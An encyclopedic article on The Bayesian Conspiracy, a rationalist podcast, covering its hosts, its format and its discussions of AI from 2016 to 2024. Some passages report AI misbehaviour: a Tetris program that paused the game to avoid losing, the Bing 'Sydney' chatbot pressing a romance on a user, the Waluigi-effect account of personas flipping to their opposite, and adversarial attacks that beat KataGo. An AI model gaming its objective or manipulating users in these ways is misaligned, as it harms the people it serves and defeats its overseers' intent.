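# The Bayesian Conspiracy: a rationalist podcast and its coverage of AI, 2016 to 2026

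## What the podcast is, who makes it and how an episode runs

The Bayesian Conspiracy is a podcast in which Eneasz Brodski, Steven Zuber and a changing set of co-hosts and guests talk about how to reason and decide well, and about other topics that interest people who care about that. The first episode came out on 18 February 2016, and new ones have followed roughly every two weeks. The hosts call it "a conversational podcast for aspiring rationalists", and most episodes are long, friendly and loosely planned. The show has devoted at least one episode each to cryonics, pregnancy, decision theory, dating, the Hawaiian monarchy and artificial intelligence. Podcast directories list it under philosophy and society, not technology.

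### The rationalist community and its reading

"Rationalist" here means a member of a loose community of people who try to think more accurately and act on what they conclude. Since the late 2000s they have gathered around a handful of blogs, local meetups and, above all, the web forum LessWrong. The forum grew out of the ideas of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to the encyclopedia entry *LessWrong*, many members share his interest in AI, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and transhumanism (using technology to get past human limits). The same interests come up repeatedly on the podcast. The hosts had made three episodes on cryonics by September 2021, and they were discussing AI years before chatbots made it an ordinary subject.

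Two of Yudkowsky's works come up constantly. The Sequences are several hundred short essays on evidence, bias, language, physics and other subjects, which he later collected as *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, or HPMOR, is a 122-chapter fan-fiction novel in which Harry, who grew up with a scientist stepfather, arrives at Hogwarts ready to run experiments on magic. Moore (2015), on the decision-making website Clearer Thinking, recommended HPMOR to people who find cognitive biases and statistical formulas "a little dry and confusing".

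### The name and the theorem

The podcast takes its name from a joke by Yudkowsky that is at least nine years older than the show. His online introduction to probability, *Bayes’ Theorem*, breaks up the mathematics with mock "Fun Facts". One describes the Bayesian Conspiracy as a "shadowy group of scientists" that controls publication, grants and tenure, with "nine silent figures" at the top. A blogger quoted the joke on 7 August 2006 in a post titled *Finding good priors is a sloved issue!*

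Yudkowsky later wrote a series of five short stories, also called *The Bayesian Conspiracy*, about a secret society whose members go by "beisutsukai", from a Japanese rendering of "Bayes" and a word for "user". According to the summaries in the LessWrong Wiki's *Beisutsukai*, a student, Brennan, joins the society, and a teacher, Jeffreyssai, explains that rationalists should be fast and gives a class one month to develop a theory. The half-serious idea behind the stories was that more people might bother to learn Bayesian reasoning if it came with robes and initiation rites. The podcast has kept little of this beyond the name, although the hosts call themselves "Conspirators".

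Bayes' theorem is a rule for working out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Yudkowsky's essay teaches it with an example. Suppose 1% of women who come for routine breast screening have cancer. The test is positive for 80% of the women who have cancer and 9.6% of those who don't. The reader has to work out how likely it is that a woman who tests positive has cancer.

Counting heads is the easiest way to the answer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. The other 9,900 are healthy, but about 950 of them test positive too. That makes 1,030 positive results, of which 80 are real, and 80 divided by 1,030 is about 7.8%. As a formula:

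P(cancer | positive) = (0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

Most people guess far higher. Yudkowsky cites studies in which only around 15% of doctors got the problem right and most put the chance between 70% and 80%. When researchers stated the problem in whole numbers of women instead of percentages, 46% of doctors got it right. The usual mistake is to look only at the test's 80% detection rate and forget how rare the disease is. The disease's 1% frequency is the prior probability, and the 7.8% is the posterior.

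A positive result changes the estimated chance of cancer because the test comes back positive at different rates for women with and without the disease. If it came back positive for 80% of both groups, a positive result would leave the chance at 1%, the same as before the test. If it came back positive for only one in a million healthy women, a positive result would raise the chance to 99.988%.

Rationalists use this vocabulary well outside medicine, speaking of their "priors" on a political question and of "updating" when news arrives. They also ask people for their P(doom), an estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The 1% can come from screening records, but nobody has a set of past civilizations that built advanced AI from which to take a starting rate for P(doom). Two careful people can therefore apply the theorem correctly and still reach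 very different estimates.

### Hosts, co-hosts and regulars

Brodski came to the show from audio fiction. In 2011, Brodski started *The Methods of Rationality Podcast* as a reading of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and it had grown to 513 episodes by 2026. The finished audiobook has six parts, the last four of which run to 47 hours. *The Bayesian Conspiracy* grew out of this work. Its first episode was an attempt to answer a question a listener had sent Brodski about the value of rationality.

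In *We Want Mor*, a series from The Methods of Rationality Podcast, Zuber takes a first-time reader, Brian, through HPMOR chapter by chapter while trying not to spoil it. Zuber was posting announcements on that podcast's site in 2020, a year after Brodski released a farewell episode there. In June 2025 the hosts interviewed the founder of SymbyAI, a startup that applies AI to reviewing and replicating research, and told listeners that Zuber worked there.

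The dates for the other co-hosts are approximate. Katrina was an early co-host who had left by 15 June 2022, when the notes to an episode on pregnancy opened with "Katrina is back!!" Jace was a regular by May 2021, when the notes to an episode on the trial of Derek Chauvin listed the team as "minus one Jace" and plus one defense lawyer. Jace and Zuber hosted an episode in January 2022 while Brodski was in Hawaii, and Jace contributed a segment on lithium in drinking water that March. In October 2024 Brodski and Zuber recorded an episode with just the two of them, which they billed as a "season one" throwback, and they remain the permanent hosts.

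Matt Freeman has never been a host but is a regular guest. Freeman appeared twice in September 2018, the second time in an episode titled "Can't Give Up Freeman", and returned in 2021 to discuss decision theory and the Guild of the Rose, a membership group for practicing rationality skills. In December 2022 Freeman gave a primer on using decision trees in everyday life, and the conversation went on to recent advances in AI. Freeman also appears in several of the show's longer discussions of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

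Many other guests come from within the circle. For a 2021 episode on raising children, the hosts wanted a parent's view and invited a listener from their Discord server who goes by Velcro. Wes Fenza, a divorce lawyer who runs a related podcast, The Mind Killer, has appeared repeatedly. Outsiders such as Nick Allardice, the head of the charity GiveDirectly, also appear, but guests are more often people the hosts already know.

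### Inside an episode

Episode 255, from early 2026, follows the usual order. The Bayesian Conspiracy's *Eneasz goes to CFAR, and Epistemically Honest Reassurance* lasts 95 minutes, which the timestamps in the show notes divide like this:

| Start | Segment | Length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0:00:00 | Opening | 0:56 |
| 0:00:56 | Announcements and feedback | 12:19 |
| 0:13:15 | Brodski at CFAR | 35:00 |
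| 0:48:15 | "Epistemically Honest Reassurance" | 41:34 |
| 1:29:49 | Guild of the Rose | 3:31 |
| 1:33:20 | Thanks to a supporter | 1:42 |

The first main segment is Brodski's account of going to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops. The second is a discussion of an essay by DaystarEld, who also writes a rationalist Pokémon serial. The second segment is more typical of the podcast. The hosts very often pick a recent essay by someone in the community or close to it, link to it in the notes and discuss it. In episodes from late 2024 and early 2025, they discussed "The Illusion of Moral Decline" by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni and "Twilight of the Edgelords" by Scott Alexander, the community's best-known blogger after Yudkowsky. The Guild of the Rose, Freeman's group, gets a few minutes near the end because it has a partnership with the podcast.

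The hosts correct themselves in the feedback segment. In February 2022 they devoted an episode to *A Chemical Hunger*, a series of posts arguing that environmental contamination, probably with lithium, caused the modern rise in obesity. They later wrote in the episode notes, as a "major update", that lithium probably isn't the cause, and by July they were discussing a rebuttal among their follow-ups. An old episode may not reflect the hosts' current views, so it's worth checking later ones.

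For years, episodes also had a regular reading group segment. It began on 24 October 2018, when the hosts announced that they would go through Yudkowsky's Sequences in chronological order and started with "The Martial Art of Rationality" and two other early essays. They usually discussed two or three posts an episode and named the next ones so that listeners could read ahead. The segment could last eight minutes or half an hour, and it sometimes came before the main topic. By October 2024 they had reached the essays on quantum mechanics, discussing "Joint Configurations" and "Distinct Configurations" in one episode. The segment has since gone on hiatus.

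Episodes also grew longer. The first four ran between 57 and 73 minutes, but in 2021 two hours was normal, and an episode on whether teenagers should have adult rights ran over three. Perhaps partly for that reason, the hosts added a short format in February 2023, the Bayes Blast, which has its own numbering and usually covers one idea. Number 37 is a seven-minute conference talk on whether to keep a promise to kill a friend's cat. Some are longer. The free version of number 31, on how wind works, lasts 18 minutes, and paying supporters get the rest.

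### Money and audience

Listeners can support the show through Patreon and, since spring 2024, through the newsletter platform Substack. The hosts announced the Substack option in a Bayes Blast. Regular episodes are free, but paying supporters get extras. For episode 255, these were the chatter before the recording and a video of the whole show. For earlier years, the show notes list a 45-minute conversation with the writer Aella and a follow-up on wireheading (stimulating the brain's pleasure centers directly) that grew to the length of a full episode. The hosts thank a supporter at the end of each regular show.

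By mid-2026 the feed of The Bayesian Conspiracy held 335 items, an average of one every 11 days. The numbered episodes had reached 265 on 1 July, so about 70 of the items are Bayes Blasts, bonus previews, announcements and similar items.

The Bayesian Conspiracy had a rating of 4.7 out of 5 on Apple Podcasts, from 46 ratings. Rephonic, a commercial podcast database, lists a different figure, 4.8 from 114 ratings, because it combines several platforms. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the show occasionally appeared in Apple's philosophy charts. Its highest recorded positions were 64th in Canada, 76th in Britain and 83rd in Germany.

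None of this gives even a rough number of listeners. People who bother to rate a podcast mostly like it already, and a place in the lower half of a national philosophy chart depends as much on the other shows' audiences as on this one's. Rephonic sells audience estimates, but it gets the hosts' names wrong, listing them as "Stephen Zuber" and "Ian Yashbrodsky", which casts doubt on its other data. The guest list is better evidence of the show's standing, and suggests that it has a secure place in the small rationalist community, whatever its reach outside. Yudkowsky came on for the third episode. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, spent two hours on the forum's history in December 2024, a month after the hosts had recorded a live show at Lighthaven, the community's venue in Berkeley.

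### Beside other podcasts about AI

Two other shows from the same community make useful comparisons. On *AXRP*, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their own papers at a technical level. One 2025 episode covers a method for finding separate mechanisms inside a neural network by breaking up its parameters, and another covers a training scheme meant to stop an AI from gaming its reward over many steps. Filan presses guests on weak points, spending whole segments on a method's failure cases or on whether an experiment tests what it is supposed to test, but the aim is to understand the work. Filan also publishes transcripts, so listeners can easily check who said what.

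Liron Shapira hosts Doom Debates, a podcast where he argues with AI researchers and public intellectuals about whether AI may soon drive humanity extinct. The guest's P(doom) is a central question. Shapira has his own position and challenges those of his guests.

The Bayesian Conspiracy is less technical than AXRP and less combative than Doom Debates. The speakers are mostly members of the rationalist community who have read an essay and want to work out what they think of it. AXRP is a much better source for the details of methods for alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. The Bayesian Conspiracy is more useful for learning how interested people, mostly not AI researchers, responded to such ideas, including the parts they misunderstood or disliked.

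The hosts argue, sometimes at length. When a Denver rationalist came on in May 2025 to explain a conversion to Christianity, the conversation took two episodes, and Brodski complained in the notes about "the abandonment of epistemics". But they also invite people to make their own case. In 2024, after comments on an earlier episode, they worried they might have misrepresented a blogger's argument for the existence of God, so they asked the blogger on to explain it and spent an hour and forty minutes on it.

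## 2016 to 2021: rationality first, with AI as one subject among many

The first episode began with a listener's question to the narrator of HPMOR, asking for evidence that rationality is useful. The hosts spent the whole hour on it. Two weeks later they discussed Yudkowsky's essay "Raising the Sanity Waterline", which proposes teaching people to think well in general instead of arguing them out of one false belief at a time. The hosts asked whether this could work and whether anyone should try it.

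The hosts soon widened their range to include cryonics, polyamory, animal minds, moral philosophy and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. Robert McIntyre, who had won a prize for preserving a small animal's brain, was a guest twice within two months. The discussion of Brodski's first trip to the Burning Man festival ran 167 minutes, longer than the show's two episodes on the Go-playing program AlphaGo combined.

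### Arbital, AlphaGo and other early AI episodes

AI still came up early. Yudkowsky's interview on 16 March 2016 was mostly about Arbital, his new website. According to the show notes, Arbital's long-term aim was to "solve online discussion", and it was starting by explaining difficult ideas. Brodski also put the interview on The Methods of Rationality Podcast, where the audience already knew Yudkowsky as the author of HPMOR, which was good publicity for a month-old show. Arbital never caught on widely, and LessWrong took over its pages in 2025.

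An episode a week later was about AlphaGo, which had just beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The guest, Patrick Chapin, a professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, explained how the program worked and went through all five games.

Go has too many possible continuations for a computer to search them all. A typical position has about 250 legal moves, compared with about 35 in chess. DeepMind, the company that made AlphaGo, narrowed the search with two neural networks. It trained one to suggest a few plausible moves, first using the games of strong human players and then using games the network played against itself. The other network estimated which side was likely to win from a position. AlphaGo used both to decide which lines of play to explore, and then chose the move that came out best.

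Lee won only the fourth game. According to Gigaom's *AI Minute*, AlphaGo had been collecting small advantages because it played to win by any margin. Lee switched to an all-or-nothing style, and another top professional called his 78th move "divine". More than 200 million people watched the match, according to DeepMind's *The Podcast*, and experts had thought such a result was about a decade away. Chapin returned in June 2017 to discuss AlphaGo's later results.

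Two months before that, the hosts had talked to Tsvi, from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This was the period's most direct discussion of alignment. The episode notes link to MIRI's research agenda and to two stories about optimization producing unintended results. In one, a program learning to play Tetris paused the game just before it would have lost, and left it paused. In the other, a researcher used artificial evolution to design a circuit that could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked, but nobody could explain how, and it depended on components that had no visible connection to the rest.

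Other early episodes approached AI indirectly. Max Harms, a novelist from the Denver rationalist community, appeared in 2017 and did not return until 2025. Brodski's other podcast serialized Harms's *Crystal Society*, a novel narrated by an AI, finishing in May 2019. In November 2017 an episode on "post scarcity", meaning an economy where machines make most things cheap, drew on *Life 3.0* by the physicist Max Tegmark. The title refers to beings that could redesign their bodies as well as their minds, whereas humans can make major changes only to their minds.

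The economist Robin Hanson was a guest on episodes 18 and 54. He is Yudkowsky's best-known opponent on whether AI would overtake humanity suddenly, but the second episode, in February 2018, was about the book *The Elephant in the Brain*. It argues that people hide selfish motives even from themselves, and that much of what they do in schools, hospitals and politics is really meant to show off or show loyalty.

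### No fire alarm

On 14 March 2018 the hosts discussed several things that rationalists were sharing online, including an essay in favor of keeping a Sabbath and Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) had announced Yudkowsky's piece five months earlier. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

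The essay starts with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those with two actors who pretended not to care. Of eight groups of three real students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Yudkowsky interprets this to mean that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person stays calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that everyone has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

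Yudkowsky then responds to people who say AGI is too far off for useful safety work. They are in effect waiting for a signal to begin, and he thinks none will come.

Part of the case is historical. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he ran one three years later. If the people doing the work could be so wrong, outsiders who know less than the leading team have little chance of predicting when an advance will come. Researchers also judge how far off an advance is by how hard the work feels with current tools, although a student can often do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier.

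He also doubts that confident forecasts have much basis. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was far away, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He also cites a survey of 352 machine learning researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Those asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance within 44 years, while others, asked about every *occupation*, gave a 50% chance within 121 years. The gap between these answers is weaker evidence than it looks because, as a commenter on the essay pointed out, the occupation group had first answered questions about a series of increasingly difficult jobs, which may have led them to give a later date.

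Yudkowsky uses AlphaGo as his example of an early sign. He thought it more significant than Deep Blue's chess victory in 1997 because its methods were fairly general, and he changed his views. But anyone could reply that Go had turned out to be easier than people thought. He expects people to be able to dismiss every later sign in the same way, up to the end.

The essay weakens the case for waiting until everyone agrees that AGI is close. It doesn't predict when AGI will arrive, and the lack of an alarm doesn't prove that AGI is close, because there would also be no alarm if it were a century away.

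Grace (2021) accepted about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms, which people constantly ignore. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm was also ringing, and the people sitting among actors still stayed put. Grace argued that concern instead builds gradually. As evidence accumulates, a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Fear of looking silly slows this process but doesn't stop it, so reducing that fear is useful.

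Yudkowsky's narrower prediction has held up well. Machines have since passed many of the proposed milestones, including conversation, art and driving, but the explainer *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* notes that people never widely took them as a sign that AGI was imminent. Public concern has still grown a great deal without people agreeing that AGI is near, which fits Grace's account better.

### A second podcast and a live audience

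On 31 March 2020, as the pandemic began, Brodski, Wesley Fenza and David Spearman launched a sister podcast, The Mind Killer, to discuss the week's news. The name comes from Yudkowsky's warning that politics is "the mind-killer", because people defend their side instead of thinking. The Bayesian Conspiracy carried the first four episodes on its own feed to help the new show get started. The older show still covered politics. In January 2021 it replaced a planned topic with a discussion of the attack on the US Capitol, and that March the two teams recorded a joint episode on libertarianism.

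Listeners were also becoming participants. By November 2019 a member of the show's Discord server had made the cover art for Zuber's HPMOR series, and another was thanked on The Methods of Rationality Podcast for running a feed. On 18 April 2021 the hosts recorded their second live episode on the server. Anyone could listen and ask for permission to speak. The episode ran for more than two and a half hours, and the hosts skipped the reading group to make room for it.

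### Newcomb's problem

In autumn 2021 the hosts devoted three episodes to decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. They had already done an episode on its most famous puzzle, Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

You can see $1,000 in one box. A second, closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already guessed your choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it guessed that you would leave the other.

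| | Million in the closed box | Closed box empty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take one box win the million 99% of the time. People who take both nearly always find the closed box empty. On average:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

With these prizes, taking only one box wins more on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

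A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it brings about, takes both boxes. The money is already in the box or it isn't, and your choice can't change that. In each column of the table, taking both pays $1,000 more. When taunted that one-boxers end up rich, the causal theorist answers that the predictor is rewarding a certain kind of person, and that those people still could have had $1,000 more. The averages of $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers are correct, but the two sides disagree about whether such averages should guide a choice that can't affect the prediction.

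In *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, the subject of episode 147, Nate Soares of MIRI argues that such problems matter constantly in ordinary life, and that perfect predictors and exact copies only make them easy to see. People read each other's faces, habits and tone of voice, and decide how far to trust someone before that person has done anything, so someone who plans to cheat may never get the chance. The notes to The Bayesian Conspiracy's *Newcomblike Problems Are The Norm* (2021) describe the episode as being about how the puzzle applies to real life.

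The philosopher Ray Briggs argues the opposite in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?*, saying that realistic cases where the theories disagree are rare, and that one can often deal with them by changing other parts of the description. For example, if keeping a promise today causes people to trust you next year, a causal decision theorist will keep it too. Soares needs cases where the other person has read you correctly, has already acted, and will never find out what you did. Such cases exist, but they are a small share of ordinary dealings, so calling them "the norm" seems too strong.

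Soares and Yudkowsky then developed their own answer, functional decision theory. Under this theory, you choose as though you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever anyone runs or models it, so you take one box. Philosophers have been hard to persuade. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed their paper for a journal and published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought the theory was mistaken and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

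The puzzle also arises in AI, because another program may well be able to predict what an AI system will do. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, by Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, studies programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, in settings where the rewards depend on what the program is likely to do. The paper proves that in some of these settings such a program can never settle on the best policy.

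The hosts' own interest was broader and looser. Episode 145 paired Newcomb's problem with "The IQ Shredder", the idea that cities like Singapore attract clever people who then have few children. Matt Freeman, who had recorded a course on decision theory, joined for episode 148, in which the discussion "ranges far afield", according to the show notes.

By then the podcast rarely covered AI, which was not the main subject of any of the 36 episodes from mid-November 2020 to early April 2022. It came up mostly in the reading group, as in January 2022, when the hosts discussed Yudkowsky's "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In that essay, a man's mother is trapped in a burning building, and he asks a wish-granting machine to get her far away from it. The building explodes and throws her body clear. The man could add conditions to rule out explosions and then everything else that might go wrong,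 but Yudkowsky argues that the list would not end until the machine had all of the man's values.

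## 2022 to 2024: language models bring AI into the show

On 20 April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the hosts published episode 160, "GAI is Imminent" (GAI stands for general AI). In the show notes, they announced "Four Major AI Advancements In One Week!" Google's language model PaLM could explain jokes and tell causes from effects, and OpenAI's DALL-E 2 made pictures from written descriptions. A less visible advance was the finding that nearly every lab had been wasting computing power when training language models.

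The hosts also mentioned a LessWrong essay, "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which asked why people who expected AI to end in disaster did so little to slow the labs down. They returned to that question a year later.

### The Chinchilla result

The finding about wasted computation came from DeepMind's paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). A language model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words and word fragments the model learns from. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so a lab with a fixed amount of computation must choose between a bigger model and more text.

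Most labs had chosen bigger models. OpenAI researchers had advised in 2020 that a lab with ten times the computation should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of various sizes and concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. It then trained a model called Chinchilla at that ratio and compared it with its earlier model, Gopher, which had four times as many parameters.

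| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

Chinchilla beat Gopher on almost every test, though it was trained with a similar amount of computation. It scored 67.6% on a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60%.

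The rule also implies that PaLM, another item on the hosts' list, was too large for the compute used to train it. Training a model with N parameters on 20N tokens takes 6 × N × 20N = 120N² operations. For PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, that gives a model of about 145 billion parameters, roughly a quarter of PaLM's size, trained on 2.9 trillion tokens.

Labs have moved on from the 20-to-1 rule. It gives the best model for a given training cost, but a company also pays every time someone uses the model, and small models are cheaper to run. In 2024 Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. Labs have also put a growing share of their computation into reinforcement learning, where a model practices tasks and gets a reward for succeeding, and into letting models reason for longer before they answer.

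### Sydney and the Waluigi effect

In January 2023 the hosts interviewed John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who gave better than even odds that people could align AI within 10 to 15 years. A few weeks later Microsoft let journalists and other testers try a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, and the chatbot behaved strangely.

In The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023), the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose described talking to the Bing chatbot on Valentine's Day after his wife had gone to bed. The chatbot told him that its name was Sydney and tried to start a romance. The Times printed the 10,000-word transcript. The chatbot insisted to another user that it was still 2022 and that the new *Avatar* film had not come out. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, at first treated this as one more factual error, but after spending longer with Sydney he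 decided that the facts didn't matter and that its personality was the real news.

Microsoft soon limited conversations to five exchanges because the odd behavior appeared mostly in long conversations. Episode 182, "The Birth and Death of Sydney", came out on 27 February, and the hosts wrote in the show notes that Microsoft had "neutered" Sydney. Nine days earlier, they had started their short format with "In Defense of Chatbot Romance". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who began a weekly AI roundup with *AI #1*, observed that people who had never worried about AI were now "freaking out".

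One explanation for Sydney starts from the fact that a model trained only to predict text can continue a story in the voice of a saint or a murderer. Further training makes one character, the helpful assistant, its usual voice. Rationalists often picture the underlying model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, and the assistant as a mask on it. According to RLHF Book's *Shoggoths*, Scott Alexander used this image in January 2023, a few weeks before Sydney appeared.

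A Bayes Blast on 17 March covered a related idea, the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. In an essay of that title, Cleo Nardo argued that training a chatbot to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out. One reason Nardo gave is that stories usually mention a rule because a character is going to break it. Another is that once a model represents a polite, loyal character in detail, specifying that character's opposite takes very little extra information.

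Nardo also argued from Bayes' theorem that the change would tend to go one way. A polite character and a villain pretending to be polite are both likely to give polite answers, so a polite answer does little to rule out the villain. A polite character is very unlikely to make a threat, so a single threat makes the villain far more probable. If this were right, long conversations should keep ending badly, but they mostly don't. Later fine-tuning experiments have given some support to the idea that a model given one bad trait can take on the whole character that goes with it.

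### Katja Grace on slowing down

In episode 183, listed with the date 22 March 2023, Brodski and Freeman discussed an essay by Katja Grace, whose criticism of the fire alarm argument came up earlier. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) observed that people who feared a world-ending machine mostly planned to build a safe one first. She thought preventing or delaying the dangerous one was an obvious option that few had considered carefully. She wrote that researchers would take on enormous technical problems in alignment but dismissed a slowdown as too difficult, without good evidence that it was harder.

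Grace's essay gives examples of valuable technologies that people have held back from developing, such as human cloning. A slowdown can begin without a world treaty, because researchers can choose other work or publish less, and governments can regulate.

The usual objection is that careful countries and companies would slow down while reckless ones went ahead. Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, replied that the race differs from an ordinary arms race because the AI itself might win. The first side to finish gains nothing if it loses control of its machine. But this reply depends on how likely loss of control is. A government that puts the risk at 1% and regards a rival's victory as a catastrophe still has reason to race, and Grace's argument can't persuade it otherwise without also changing that estimate.

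Other critics worried about an "overhang". If chips keep improving while labs hold back, the labs could make one large jump when they resume, leaving less time to study the systems in between. This is a good argument against a short pause that leaves chip production alone, but a weaker one against a slowdown that also limits chips. Some also thought safety work mainly lacked good ideas and people to carry them out. If so, delay helps only if somebody uses the extra time.

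The subject soon spread beyond the rationalist community. A week after the episode, an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 was in the news, and the notes to the next episode linked to a reporter's question about AI doom at a White House briefing.

### An optimist's case

The show was sometimes hopeful that spring. In May, Freeman and Brodski recorded a Bayes Blast about OpenAI's attempt to have GPT-4 explain every neuron in the much older GPT-2, which they considered good news about the risk of doom. Later that month, Freeman returned for a full episode on living through the early singularity, the point where technology starts to change faster than people can follow. Brodski's main conclusion was that people should be ancestors their descendants would be proud of.

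Episode 189, on 14 June, introduced David Youssef of the Guild of the Rose as an "AI Bloomer", the opposite of a doomer. According to The Bayesian Conspiracy, Youssef had useful advice on using ChatGPT at work and thought that AIs would keep humans around. The show accompanied the work advice with a link to a cautionary story about Samsung employees leaking chip secrets through ChatGPT.

Youssef's claim about survival is weaker than it may sound. An AI could keep humans around because it cares about them, finds them useful, or doesn't think removing them is worth the trouble, and people would have a very different future in each case. Only the first case looks much like successful alignment. Usefulness is a weak reason for optimism because it lasts only until machines can do the same work more cheaply.

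### The KataGo correction

Freeman returned in the second half of 2023 for episode 195, "KataGo vs AlphaGo: Fight!" According to the show notes, KataGo was an adversary built to beat AlphaGo and did so 94% of the time with 8% of the computation. This is wrong. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program that grew out of the same line of research as AlphaGo, the program that had beaten Lee Sedol. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang and colleagues trained other programs to beat KataGo, and AlphaGo wasn't involved.

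Their best adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength. It played by the ordinary rules, but during training it played KataGo repeatedly and could consult KataGo's network to predict its replies. It learned to build a group of stones that KataGo would surround, then to surround KataGo's ring of stones from outside. KataGo did not detect the danger to the ring until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, learned the trick and won 14 of 15 games with it.

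The adversary was bad at Go in general. The team reported in *Human games* that Wang, a novice, beat it convincingly. The adversary also won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, so it had found a weakness in KataGo more than in Go programs generally.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. But a version from December 2023 lost 91% of its games to a new attack, described in *Adversarial policies in Go*, that led it to give away two stones.

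The essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* goes too far if "superhuman" means playing better than people in ordinary games. In a 2026 match that Lantz discussed in *Go Lives*, the Korean champion Shin Jinseo beat KataGo two games to one, but Shin had a two-stone head start, worth roughly an extra move. KataGo was still stronger in even games. The research's narrower and more worrying implication for safety is that a system can beat every expert in normal use and still lose to a simple plan that was absent from its training. More skill, and even training against the known attack, may not remove such weaknesses.

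### The Center for AI Policy and OpenAI's board

In the essay, Grace had asked people to take regulation seriously. In December 2023 the hosts talked to Jason Green-Lowe and Jakub Kraus of the Center for AI Policy, a small Washington organization that wanted Congress to require safety standards for advanced AI. According to the LessWrong post *Talking with people who speak to congressional staffers*, the two guests had met more than 50 staffers and were drafting a model bill. The post recommended the episode as an entry-level account.

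The Center published the bill in April 2024. It would have created a federal agency for advanced AI, required developers of the riskiest systems to get a permit, and given the agency emergency powers to stop dangerous work. Congress passed no such law, and the Center ran out of money and shut down in 2025. The bill's failure shows that 50 meetings were far from enough to get a law passed, but it is little evidence about whether permits would have worked, since nobody tried them.

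In episode 204, *Simulacra Levels with Zvi and More*, released on 24 January 2024, Mowshowitz spent about fifteen minutes on the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, before turning to the main topic, the different things people try to achieve by speaking. OpenAI's nonprofit board had fired Altman the previous November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. In his essay on the affair, which is linked in the episode notes, Mowshowitz treats it mainly as a fight over who would control the board. The board had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make the staff accept the decision, which is a serious problem for any safety plan that relies on a board saying no.

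In early 2024 The Bayesian Conspiracy released two extra episodes in which AskWho, a listener, used AI-generated voices to narrate articles the hosts were discussing. The second ran for just over three hours.

### Are language models aligned by default?

At the end of May 2024, Freeman returned for episode 213, "Are Transformer Models Aligned By Default?" A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all language models. It would be aligned by default if ordinary training, first to predict human writing and then on people's feedback, were enough to produce a system with good aims. Wentworth had used the phrase for a similar idea in 2020.

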